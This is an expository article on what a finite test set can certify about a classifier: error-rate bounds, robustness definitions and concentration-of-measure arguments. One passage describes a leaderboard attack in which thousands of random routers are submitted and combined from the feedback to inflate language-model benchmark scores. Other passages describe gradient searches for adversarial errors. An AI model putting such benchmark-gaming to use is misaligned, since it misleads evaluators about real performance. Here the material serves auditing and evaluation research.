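# Certifying a classifier's decision boundary from a finite test set in high dimensions

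## What an auditor tries to certify with a test set

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Hospitals use classifiers to sort scans, and banks use them to accept or refuse credit applications. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a buyer or an internal reviewer, usually starts with a test set, which is a set of inputs with known correct labels drawn independently from a stated distribution. The developer has not used these inputs to train the classifier or to choose it over other versions. A test set holds perhaps a few thousand cases, but the classifier returns a class for every possible input, and there are usually far more of those than any test could cover. The auditor has to work out what they can conclude about the untested inputs from the tested ones.

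A classifier F takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and assigns it a class F(x). A greyscale scan of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 brightness values between 0 and 1, and F returns "tumour" or "clear". A loan application might have twenty fields, such as income, age and existing debt, and F returns "approve" or "refuse". Each input is a point in a space with n axes, where n is 4,096 for the scan and twenty for the loan application. In many systems F is a neural network that computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score.

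### Why test points miss the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, define an input as lying on the boundary if every ball around it, however small, contains two inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. They add that for a two-class network built from smooth functions and trained from a random start, the boundary is with probability 1 a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Such a surface has area but no volume, so if the test inputs come from a distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the space, the chance that any of them falls exactly on the boundary is zero.

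Real inputs are discrete. Ages come in whole years and pixels in perhaps 256 shades, so the inputs form a fine grid, and the boundary mostly runs between the grid points. This hardly changes the auditor's position, because any claim about the boundary is still an inference from test inputs on one side of it or the other. If two scans receive different answers, the boundary must cross the straight line between them, but the auditor can't tell from those two answers where it crosses, how many times, or how close it comes to either scan.

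### Three statements that people call "certified"

A certificate is a statement about the classifier that holds for certain, or with a stated confidence, given stated assumptions. People use the word for at least three different statements, and a good deal of confusion comes from proving one and advertising another. The most familiar is a bound on the error rate:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[F(x)\neq y]\le\beta$$

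In words: draw a case from the distribution D, that is, an input x together with its true label y, and the probability that the classifier gets it wrong is at most β. The inputs on which the classifier is wrong make up its error set, and the error rate is the probability of landing in that set. A test set supplies a value for β. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction ê of m test inputs, then, in the form that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives,

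$$\beta=\hat e+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

is a valid bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The number 1 − δ is the confidence level. It describes the luck of the draw, since the error rate itself is fixed and only the test set varies: an auditor who works at 95% confidence, with a fresh test set each time, will on average state a false bound in at most one audit out of twenty. With 10,000 test inputs and 95% confidence the square root comes to about 1.4 percentage points. The number of axes, n, does not appear, so the margin is the same for the scan and for the loan.

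The formula assumes that the test points are drawn independently of one another and that the classifier was fixed before they were drawn. Ten thousand scans from three hundred patients are not ten thousand independent draws. The bound also does not hold if the developer used the test set to pick the best of fifty versions. It applies only to the distribution D. If the hospital buys a different scanner, the inputs stop following D (distribution shift) and the certificate is no longer valid.

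Local robustness is a statement about the surroundings of one input. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\forall x':\ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x)=F(x')$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and the arrow means "implies". The condition holds at a fixed input x if the classifier assigns the same class to every input x′ within distance ε of x, so no part of the decision boundary is closer to x than ε. The formula doesn't include the true label y, so a classifier can meet the condition at x and still misclassify x.

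The double bars stand for a distance measure, which the auditor has to choose. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. Largest-coordinate distance is the biggest change in any single coordinate. In the scan, a change of 0.01 to every pixel has a largest-coordinate distance of 0.01 and a Euclidean distance of 0.64, while a change of 0.64 to only one pixel has a distance of 0.64 by both measures. For the loan, neither distance means much until someone has decided how many pounds of income count the same as one year of age. Much of the certificate's value depends on that decision. There will always be applicants just above the cut-off who would be refused if their income were slightly lower, and this should not be called a defect.

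A certificate of this kind covers one neighbourhood, so the auditor must choose which inputs to check. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) observes that no principled guidance exists for this choice and that people tend to make it ad hoc. One sensible approach is to draw the inputs at random, check local robustness at each, and then bound the fraction of D on which it fails, with the same square root as before. Sampling justifies the bound on that fraction but not the "for every x′" claim inside it, which the auditor must establish separately at each sampled input.

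A global property lets both inputs range over a whole region R of the input space:

$$\forall x,x'\in R:\ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x)=F(x')$$

A classifier that gives more than one answer cannot meet this requirement over the full space because, as Leino and colleagues point out, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. They add an extra answer, "abstain", which the classifier gives in a strip between the classes. Any two inputs within ε of each other must then receive the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A bank could refer applications in the strip to a loan officer. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) instead relaxes the requirement for inputs close to the decision borders. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global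 robustness, so anyone who reads that a classifier is "globally robust" needs the formula to know what is being claimed.

Some global properties need no such repair. The work on two-safety properties also covers fairness, which in its simplest form requires the loan classifier F to give the same answer for any two applications that differ only in age or gender. A classifier that ignores those two fields satisfies this requirement. If F uses them, an auditor can disprove the requirement with a single pair that gets different answers, but can prove it by testing only if the tests cover every such pair. With twenty fields and ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ possible applications.

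An auditor cannot learn any of this from the error rate. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example in which the inputs are square images that contain one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel of a vertical-line image is also brighter by a tiny amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a. If the images are 50 by 50 pixels and a = 0.0001, there are 100 possible images. A classifier that adds up all the pixels and compares the total with 50 gets every one right, because the totals are 50.25 for vertical lines and 49.75 for horizontal ones. Its error rate is zero, and the auditor has tested every image that can occur. Yet darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by 0.0001 brings it to the boundary, at a Euclidean distance of only 0.005, because the classifier has learned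 overall brightness instead of the direction of the line, which stands out from its background by a full unit of brightness. Conversely, a classifier that approves every loan is perfectly robust, because no change to an application alters its decision, but it is useless because it cannot tell good applicants from bad ones.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

With sample access, the auditor sees random inputs and the classifier's outputs on them, as when a bank hands over a log of last year's decisions. With query access, the auditor chooses the inputs, and can submit the same application twice with only the age changed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call this "black-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They define white-box access as full access to the system, including the network's weights, internal activations and gradients (the directions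 in which its scores change fastest). They also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and internal findings. This matters even for a plain error rate, because without some of it the auditor has only the developer's word that the test set was not used in training.

Query access gives an auditor the classifier's output on any input, but not the true label. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this limit with medical diagnosis. Researchers can run an expensive test on any patient in their database, but they cannot find out whether that patient would still have the disease if some of his features were different, and they cannot diagnose a patient they have made up. Auditors therefore need real cases to measure the error rate, which depends on true labels. Local robustness and the fairness property depend only on the classifier's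 outputs, so invented inputs work as well as real ones for testing them.

### Two meanings of "concentration"

Arguments both for and against relying on samples use the term "concentration". A concentration inequality bounds how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true average. The square-root formula above comes from one such inequality, Hoeffding's, which supports the auditor's use of a sample.

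Concentration of measure is a fact about space. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, states it for sets: take any set A that holds at least half of the probability, add all the points within a distance t of it, and in many high-dimensional spaces the enlarged set is almost everything. On the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with probability spread evenly and distance measured along the surface, the part left out is at most

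$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-2)t^2/2}$$

When n = 4,096 and t = 0.1, less than a billionth of the sphere lies farther than t from A. When n = 20, the bound is 0.57, which is uninformative because at most half of the sphere was outside A to begin with. If a classifier on the 4,096-dimensional sphere puts exactly half of the points in each class, almost every point lies within 0.1 of the opposite class, and therefore of the boundary, although two random points are typically about 1.57 apart. A test set of a few thousand widely scattered points would not reveal this. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the argument from half of the space to error sets of small but fixed probability. Scans are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result a warning about geometry rather than a proof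 about real images.

The two meanings are closely related, because Talagrand derives a statement about functions from the one about sets. Suppose a function changes by at most t when its input moves by t. If A is the set of points where the function is at or below its median, then almost every point lies within t of A, so the function exceeds its median by at most t almost everywhere. The average result on a test set is such a function, because replacing one of the m test inputs changes it by at most 1/m. It is defined on a space with one axis per test input, so the dimension that helps the auditor is the test set size m, whereas the input size n is the dimension that can hide a nearby boundary.

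### Where the views part

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what a finite sample can show. Some hold that error rates are enough, and Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that researchers should switch to the test set bound when reporting results. Others hold that high-dimensional geometry makes sampling inadequate. They can point to adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to change the classifier's answer, which Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found for most of the images they tried on several accurate networks. A more hopeful group uses samples to certify something weaker than a property of every input, such as robustness to most nearby inputs. Still others accept only proof. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification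 from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that certifying exact correctness from examples alone can take exponentially many of them. Formal verification doesn't rely on examples, because it proves by computation that a property holds for every input in a region, but *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) concedes that global robustness appears significantly harder to check than local robustness. The disagreement is largely about which property the auditor wants to certify and who or what chooses the inputs, since random sampling will rarely find a weak spot that a determined applicant could find by searching. It is also about what the auditor may assume about the classifier, for instance that its boundary is smooth, and whether the auditor sees only a log of past decisions or can also query the model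 and inspect its parameters.

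## The case that test sets suffice: error rates can be bounded in any dimension

If a classifier's error rate is at most 1%, a hospital that runs 50,000 scans through it each year can expect no more than 500 errors, wherever the decision boundary runs through the 4,096-dimensional input space. People who hold that a test set is enough argue that a badly placed stretch of boundary does harm only when real cases land on the wrong side of it, and that such cases will turn up just as often in a random sample. The test scans contain ordinary scanner noise, so the measured error rate already includes any errors the noise causes.

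The approach also doesn't require the auditor to assume that the boundary is smooth or to read the model's parameters. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same statistics to decide whether to accept control software for systems such as radio networks. Vendors often deliver this software as a sealed program or a remote service to protect their intellectual property.

### Why the input dimension drops out

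For each test case, the auditor writes down 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the cases are independent draws from D and the classifier is fixed, these digits behave like tosses of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability p, the error rate. The auditor only has to estimate p, which is the same task whether each input has twenty numbers or 4,096.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the observed error fraction ê is likely to lie from p after m tosses:

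$$\Pr\big(|\hat e-p|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

The right-hand side contains the number of test cases m and the margin t, but not the input dimension n. Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin from the previous section, √(ln(2/δ)/2m), which is about 1.4 percentage points either way for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence. If the classifier gets 300 of the 10,000 cases wrong, its error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4% with the same confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

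The data needed to train a classifier can grow quickly with the dimension, because the developer has to pick one boundary out of an enormous number of possible ones. The auditor doesn't have this problem, because the classifier is already finished when they test it.

### Exact bounds and the rule of three

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a fair coin. A coin that comes up 1 only once in a hundred tosses varies much less. The Clopper-Pearson method takes advantage of this by using the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of every possible number of errors. Suppose the classifier makes k errors on m cases. For each candidate error rate p, the auditor computes the chance of seeing k errors or fewer. If that chance is below 5%, the auditor rejects p as too high. The largest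 p that survives is the upper bound:

$$U=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j}\ge 0.05\Big\}$$

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) sets out the method's two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, while Hoeffding's margin gives 0 to 2.4%. People call the method "exact" because its confidence is never below the stated level. Its confidence is often a little above that level, so the interval can be wider than necessary. GS and colleagues warn against the more familiar normal approximation, which is unreliable when the error rate is close to 0 and gives an interval of zero width when there are no errors.

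When k = 0 the sum has only one term, the chance that all m cases come out right, and the upper bound solves

$$(1-p)^m=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives m ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/m. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no errors in 1,000 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3%, whereas a one-sided Hoeffding bound would be 3.9%.

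The table shows how many error-free cases an auditor needs for a given bound at 95% confidence. The last column is for ten classifiers, or ten settings of one classifier, that must all meet the bound at once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) calculate the figures for 5% and 1% in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, and the lower rows follow from the same formula.

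| Bound on the error rate | Cases for one classifier | Cases for each of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 5.3 million |

A bank with a long log of labelled decisions could supply enough cases for the last row, but most hospitals could not. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion cases for the same bound. Failures much rarer than that bound are a separate problem.

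These figures assume that the test finds no errors. A single error in 1,000 cases raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%. An error-free result on a small sample is also weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a system that fails once in a thousand attempts will pass all 313 prompts in a test set 73% of the time.

### The conditions

The classifier must stay fixed, because every randomly drawn test case must have the same probability of error. A vendor who retrains the model after the audit has a new classifier with an unknown error rate. The auditor's plan must also stay fixed. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, and requires the auditor to set the number of test documents before seeing any results. An auditor who starts again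 after every error, until 299 cases in a row are correct, will eventually pass almost any classifier. Anyone who wants to stop early needs a sequential method, whose bounds stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

The draws must be independent, and 10,000 scans from 300 patients are not. If the classifier gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test set has only 300 independent draws. A test with no errors then bounds the error rate at 1%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent scans would give.

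The test cases must also come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used, and this condition can matter more than the statistical margin. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, and attributes most of the drop to distribution shift. Since even a careful attempt to reproduce the same distribution can miss by more than the 1.4-point margin, a hospital in another city cannot safely assume that the certificate applies there. Where labels arrive late, as they do for fraud, even the bank's own test set comes from an earlier period.

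Finally, the classifier must be chosen without using the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that once the choice of model depends on test results, the model and the test set are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. A developer who keeps the best-scoring version is partly selecting for luck on those test cases.

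The damage depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the candidate versions exist before anyone looks at the test set, the correction is small. With M versions, the auditor allows each one a failure probability of δ/M, so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For thirty versions and 10,000 cases, the margin grows from 1.4 to 1.9 points. Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, which trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, is consistent with this. In each run they drew thirty random configurations, then compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Selecting on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but the effect was mild compared with the variation between random data splits, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Stable rankings will reassure a developer who is comparing models, but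 an auditor who certifies an absolute error rate still needs the wider margin or fresh data.

The danger is greater when the developer uses each score to design the next version. Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to track the best score accurately over k such submissions. The size needs to grow only as log k when the number of criteria is small and fixed, but as √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random "routers", each of which decides which of two models answers a given question. They then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard released task-by-task scores for every router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the combined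 router came first on the reused questions, but not on held-out ones, in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

Ordinary developers do not behave like this, and Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions (public machine-learning contests) that found little evidence of severe overfitting from leaderboard reuse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) collects possible explanations, including that problems with many classes leave less room to exploit a test set. It also describes a proposal to estimate overfitting from how long a description a referee would need to reconstruct the model, if the referee knew the field but not the test results. A short description can hold few details of the test set. All this makes published benchmarks more believable than the worst case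 would suggest. But a published benchmark is still a poor basis for certifying a product when the vendor has money at stake and the auditor could use a fresh test set that the vendor has never seen.

### What subgroups and menus of settings cost

A bound on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. If the overall rate is 1% and all the errors fall on a group that makes up 5% of patients, the classifier is wrong about one in five of them. To rule this out, the auditor tests the group as a separate population. Certifying an error rate of 1% takes 299 error-free cases from the group, which requires about 6,000 random cases from the whole population. For ten groups at once, the table gives 528 cases per group. If the smallest group makes up 5% of the population, about 10,600 random cases are enough for all ten. If the auditor can see who belongs to which group before paying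 for labels, 5,280 labels are enough.

The number of cases required per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups would raise the requirement from 299 cases per group to 1,673. The main difficulty is finding members of a rare group.

The labels must also cover the items the classifier did not select, if the aim is to bound how many it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study filters that select items from a large collection for human review, and ask how an auditor can bound the number of relevant items left out. A classifier that sends "tumour" scans to a radiologist and files the rest as clear is such a filter. They prove that labels on the selected items alone cannot give a useful bound, because the auditor would see the same data even if every unselected item were relevant. A hospital that follows up only the flagged scans therefore cannot usefully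 bound the number of tumours it missed, and someone has to re-read a random sample of the cleared scans.

Suppose there are 70,000 cleared scans and the hospital wants to rule out 700 or more missed tumours. By the rule of three, it is enough to re-read 299 of the scans and find no tumours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a lower limit, which applies even to an audit that chooces each scan based on all the earlier ones. To pass a faultless classifier at least 95% of the time and a bad one at most 5% of the time, such an audit must label at least 90 cleared scans on average. This is good support for the test-set view, since the simplest audit needs at most about three times as many labels as the best possible one.

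A bound on missed tumours as a share of all scans can mislead when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients have a tumour and the audit certifies that missed tumours make up at most 0.5% of all scans, the classifier may be missing half of all tumours. Certifying that it misses at most 1% of tumours takes 299 confirmed tumours without a miss. Finding that many takes about 30,000 random scans, so the rarest class largely determines the size of the clinical sample needed.

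Many classifiers have an adjustable threshold, and the buyer wants the setting that flags the fewest scans while still catching enough tumours. Testing ten settings at once requires 528 cases for each. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a method that needs fewer cases when the settings form a sequence, each flagging fewer scans than the last. The auditor fixes the target beforehand, tests the settings in order from the most cautious, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% level because misses can only increase along the sequence. A false certificate therefore requires the first setting that misses too many tumours to pass its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

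Refuting a vendor's claim about a menu is harder. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider a vendor who says that some setting lets the classifier decide at least a fraction κ of cases, and pass on the rest, while being wrong on at most a fraction α of those it decides. If the auditor shows that one setting fails, the vendor can point to another. The natural test rejects the claim only if every setting fails its own test. This needs no correction for the size of the menu, because if the claim is true then one particular setting makes it true, and that setting will rarely fail. The size of the menu still affects how many cases the auditor needs. If each setting accepts up to K separate ranges of the classifier's score, and every setting exceeds the permitted error by at least γ, the number required is roughly

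$$\frac{K}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}$$

up to logarithmic factors, when γ is small and K is large. With many settings to choose from, one of them is likely to look good on the audit data by luck, and it takes more data to expose it. The second fraction is 1 when the classifier must decide half the cases and 1/9 when it must decide 90%, because a vendor who can pass on only a few cases has little room to hide errors. In simulations with K = 4, the extra cases that the menu required were 4.4 times fewer at 90% than at 50%. An auditor who fails to refute the claim has not certified any of the settings.

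### Rare errors and the "verification tax"

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that better models are harder to audit for calibration, the match between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated classifier reports 90% confidence, it is right nine times out of ten. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Wang's basic lower bound compares two situations. A classifier always reports a confidence of 1 − ε. In one situation it is right exactly that often, and in the other it is right slightly less often, by an amount g. The auditor can tell them apart only by counting errors, and the observed error fraction fluctuates by about √(ε/m). If g is smaller than this, no method can reliably detect it. When the gap is free to vary with the stated confidence, the limit on precision becomes roughly

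$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

where L caps how fast the gap can change as the confidence changes. Wang gives a method that achieves this rate, and leaves open whether a remaining logarithmic factor in the lower bound is real.

Setting g equal to ε in the basic bound gives a threshold at mε ≈ 1. The product mε is the expected number of errors in the sample, so an auditor below the threshold expects to see less than one error and has almost no data on errors. The rule of three, which requires 95% confidence, raises the threshold to mε = 3. A better model is harder to audit only in the sense that its calibration is harder to measure as a proportion of the error rate. In absolute terms, the auditor measures it more precisely, because both limits get smaller as ε falls for a fixed sample size.

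Wang applies the cube-root formula to eleven AI benchmarks, with L and the unknown constant set to 1, and finds that on seven of them the typical claimed improvement is below the resulting calibration limit. But developers mostly claim improvements in accuracy on these benchmarks, and Wang's own limit for accuracy, 2√(ε(1 − ε)/m), is much lower. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the calibration limit is 3.9 percentage points and the accuracy limit is 1.5, while typical claimed gains are 2 to 5. The midpoint of the typical gain is large enough to detect under the accuracy limit on six of the seven benchmarks.

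Several of Wang's other figures are wrong. For MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Wang gives a calibration limit of 0.028 and calls calibration 4.7 times harder to verify than accuracy. The formula gives 0.025, which makes the ratio about 4.1. Wang also says that the three models tested cannot be ranked on 65% of MMLU's 57 subjects, but the limits behind that figure match a calculation that divides by 57 for every subject, however many questions it has. For professional law, which has 1,534 questions, Wang lists a limit of 0.175, but the formula gives about 0.06. The main text puts the "verification horizon", the model size beyond which passive testing is supposed to fail, at about ten million parameters, but the stated inputs give 14,000. The assumption behind the horizon also implies an error rate below two in a million for a model with 405 billion parameters, whose error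 rate Wang measured at 16%.

The mistake that matters most for auditors is in the subgroup example, where Wang multiplies the number of labels by ten as if each group needed its own random sample, though one sample serves all of them. Wang considers ten groups, the smallest of them 5% of the population, with an error rate of 5% and a required precision of 0.02, and calculates that the audit needs 1.25 million labels. This exceeds the roughly 700,000 labelled medical images that Wang counts as available, so Wang concludes that such an audit is infeasible. With one shared sample, the formula requires 125,000 labels, which is well within the supply.

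Even with the arithmetic corrected, these results concern confidence, not the decision boundary. A developer can rescale a classifier's confidence scores in a way that changes its calibration but leaves every decision, and therefore the boundary, unchanged.

### Where the errors lie

The error-rate certificate is also limited because the auditor scores each test case as 0 or 1 and doesn't record where it lies in the input space. Suppose two scan classifiers are each wrong on 0.2% of cases. One makes all its errors on images from a single faulty machine. The other's errors are scattered so finely that a tiny change in brightness could turn almost any correctly classified scan into an error. Both have the same chance of getting through 1,000 test cases without an error, and either would then be certified as having an error rate of at most 0.3%. The two are equally good for a hospital whose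 scans arrive at random from D, but classifiers with the same two error patterns could be very different for a bank, where an applicant who finds one wrongly approved application can submit more like it.

An auditor who wants to know where the errors are can divide the input space into regions and treat each one as a subgroup, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. Splitting each of the loan application's twenty fields in two makes about a million regions, and 299 error-free cases in each would take more than 300 million labelled applications. Splitting the scan's inputs the same way makes a number of regions that is 1,234 digits long. A defender of test sets can fairly answer that, as long as the inputs keep coming from D, almost all of these regions contain no real cases, so nobody needs a certificate for them.

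## The case from concentration of measure: a low error rate can leave most inputs close to an error

The geometric argument against relying on samples is that in some high-dimensional spaces, any set of errors large enough for a test set to detect is close to almost every input, wherever the errors lie. Of two scan classifiers with the same error rate, a buyer would prefer one whose errors are all far from most inputs, because a correctly classified scan would usually have to change a great deal to be misclassified. In these spaces, no classifier with a detectable error rate has that property.

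### Why even the best arrangement of errors is close by

Suppose each input is a random point on the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface. A cap is the set of all points within some distance of a pole. By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, no set of a given size has a smaller neighbourhood of any given width than a cap of the same size. (Similarly, on a flat surface, the circle has the shortest edge of all shapes with a given area.) For a given error rate, putting all the errors in one cap therefore keeps as many inputs as possible far from an error.

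To see how far away that is, place the pole on the first axis, so that the cap consists of all points whose first coordinate is above some value b. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the square of the first coordinate is 1/n on average. For large n the coordinate itself follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. If the cap holds a fraction p of the sphere, it therefore begins at about b = z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The median input has a first coordinate of 0, which puts it on the equator, at a distance of about b from the cap. So for any error set of size p,

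$$\text{median distance to an error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{z}{\sqrt n}$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values. With an error rate of 0.1%, z is 3.09 and √n is 55.4, so the median input lies within about 0.056 of an error. By comparison, two random inputs are typically 1.57 apart. A step of length 0.056 in a random direction would almost never reach the error.

The table gives the bound for smaller error rates at n = 3,072 and the number of error-free tests needed to establish each rate at 95% confidence.

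| Error rate | Largest possible median distance to an error | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.042 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.056 | 2,995 |
| one in a million | 0.086 | about 3 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.127 | about 3 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻²⁸ | 0.200 | about 3 × 10²⁸ |

No test set could certify a doubling of the median distance to the nearest error from 0.1 to 0.2. This distance depends heavily on the dimension. At n = 20, an error rate of 0.1% allows a median distance of 0.69, which is nearly half the distance between two random inputs and shouldn't be a concern.

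The same reasoning limits what anyone can truthfully claim about robustness. If the error rate is p, the fraction of inputs within distance ε of an error is at least about

$$\Phi(\varepsilon\sqrt n - z)$$

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Suppose a vendor claims that for 90% of inputs on this sphere, the classifier is right everywhere within 0.1 of the input. An auditor tests 10,000 random inputs and finds ten errors. The Clopper-Pearson interval puts the error rate at 0.048% or more, and the formula then places at least 98.7% of inputs within 0.1 of an error. The auditor has refuted the vendor's claim without searching for a single adversarial perturbation.

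If the test had found no errors, it would have neither refuted nor supported the claim. The true error rate might be zero, but after 10,000 error-free tests it could also be 0.03%, and at that rate the median distance to an error is at most 0.062.

An auditor can infer a failure of local robustness from nearby errors only by assuming that small changes to an input don't change its true label. Under that assumption, a correctly classified input with an error nearby also has part of the decision boundary nearby.

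### The experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial task. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, 10 million from each sphere.

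The search for errors started from random points and moved each one step by step in the direction that most increased the network's loss. Each point stayed on its own sphere, so its true label could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Since the search can miss the nearest error, the true average distance to the nearest error may be below 0.18.

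This is consistent with the cap argument. The classifier made no errors on ten million inputs from the inner sphere, so at 95% confidence its error rate there is below three in ten million. For that rate and n = 500, the formula gives 0.22, so even a test this large could not have certified a median distance above 0.22. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

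Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and measured the error rate and the average distance to an error at several points during training. The distances were always close to the largest that the error rate allowed, both for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters and for a much simpler "quadratic" network. On this task, increasing the average distance much further would therefore have required a lower error rate.

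The quadratic network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and 500 coefficients determine its shape. The network classifies both spheres perfectly if and only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. It reached such a solution with unlimited training data, so the task itself does not make errors unavoidable. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside the range. (The text of the paper gives 325 out of 500 and a figure caption gives 394.) The test found no errors because the effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a typical input. An auditor could tell from the parameters that this network makes errors, but would have seen no sign of them with sample access alone.

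### Theorems for other input spaces

Talagrand states concentration of measure for sets that hold at least half of the probability, but most error sets hold far less. Mahloujifar and colleagues handle these smaller sets in two steps. Let p be the error rate, and choose a distance t large enough that, for any set holding at least half of the probability, the inputs farther than t from it have total probability below p. Suppose that less than half of all inputs lay within t of an error. The remaining inputs would then hold more than half of the probability, and every error would be farther than t from all of them. The errors would therefore have total probability below p, which contradicts the definition of p. So at least half of all inputs lie within t of an error. The second step extends the distance by a similar amount, which brings in nearly all the other inputs.

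The theorem holds for any type of classifier and any boundary shape, provided that the input distribution concentrates and the error rate isn't vanishingly small for the dimension. Uniform distributions on a sphere or in a cube concentrate, and so do normal distributions. So does any distribution with independent coordinates, if distance means the number of coordinates changed. In that case, the number of coordinates an attacker needs to change grows only as √n.

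Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that holds even for classifiers with no errors. Their inputs lie in a cube in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, as pixel values do. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. (With two or more classes there is always at least one.) The rest of the cube then has a volume of at least a half, so nearly every point in the cube is close to it. If U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread over the cube, then a random input from the class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a different answer with probability at least

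$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a typing error and gives the corrected form above.

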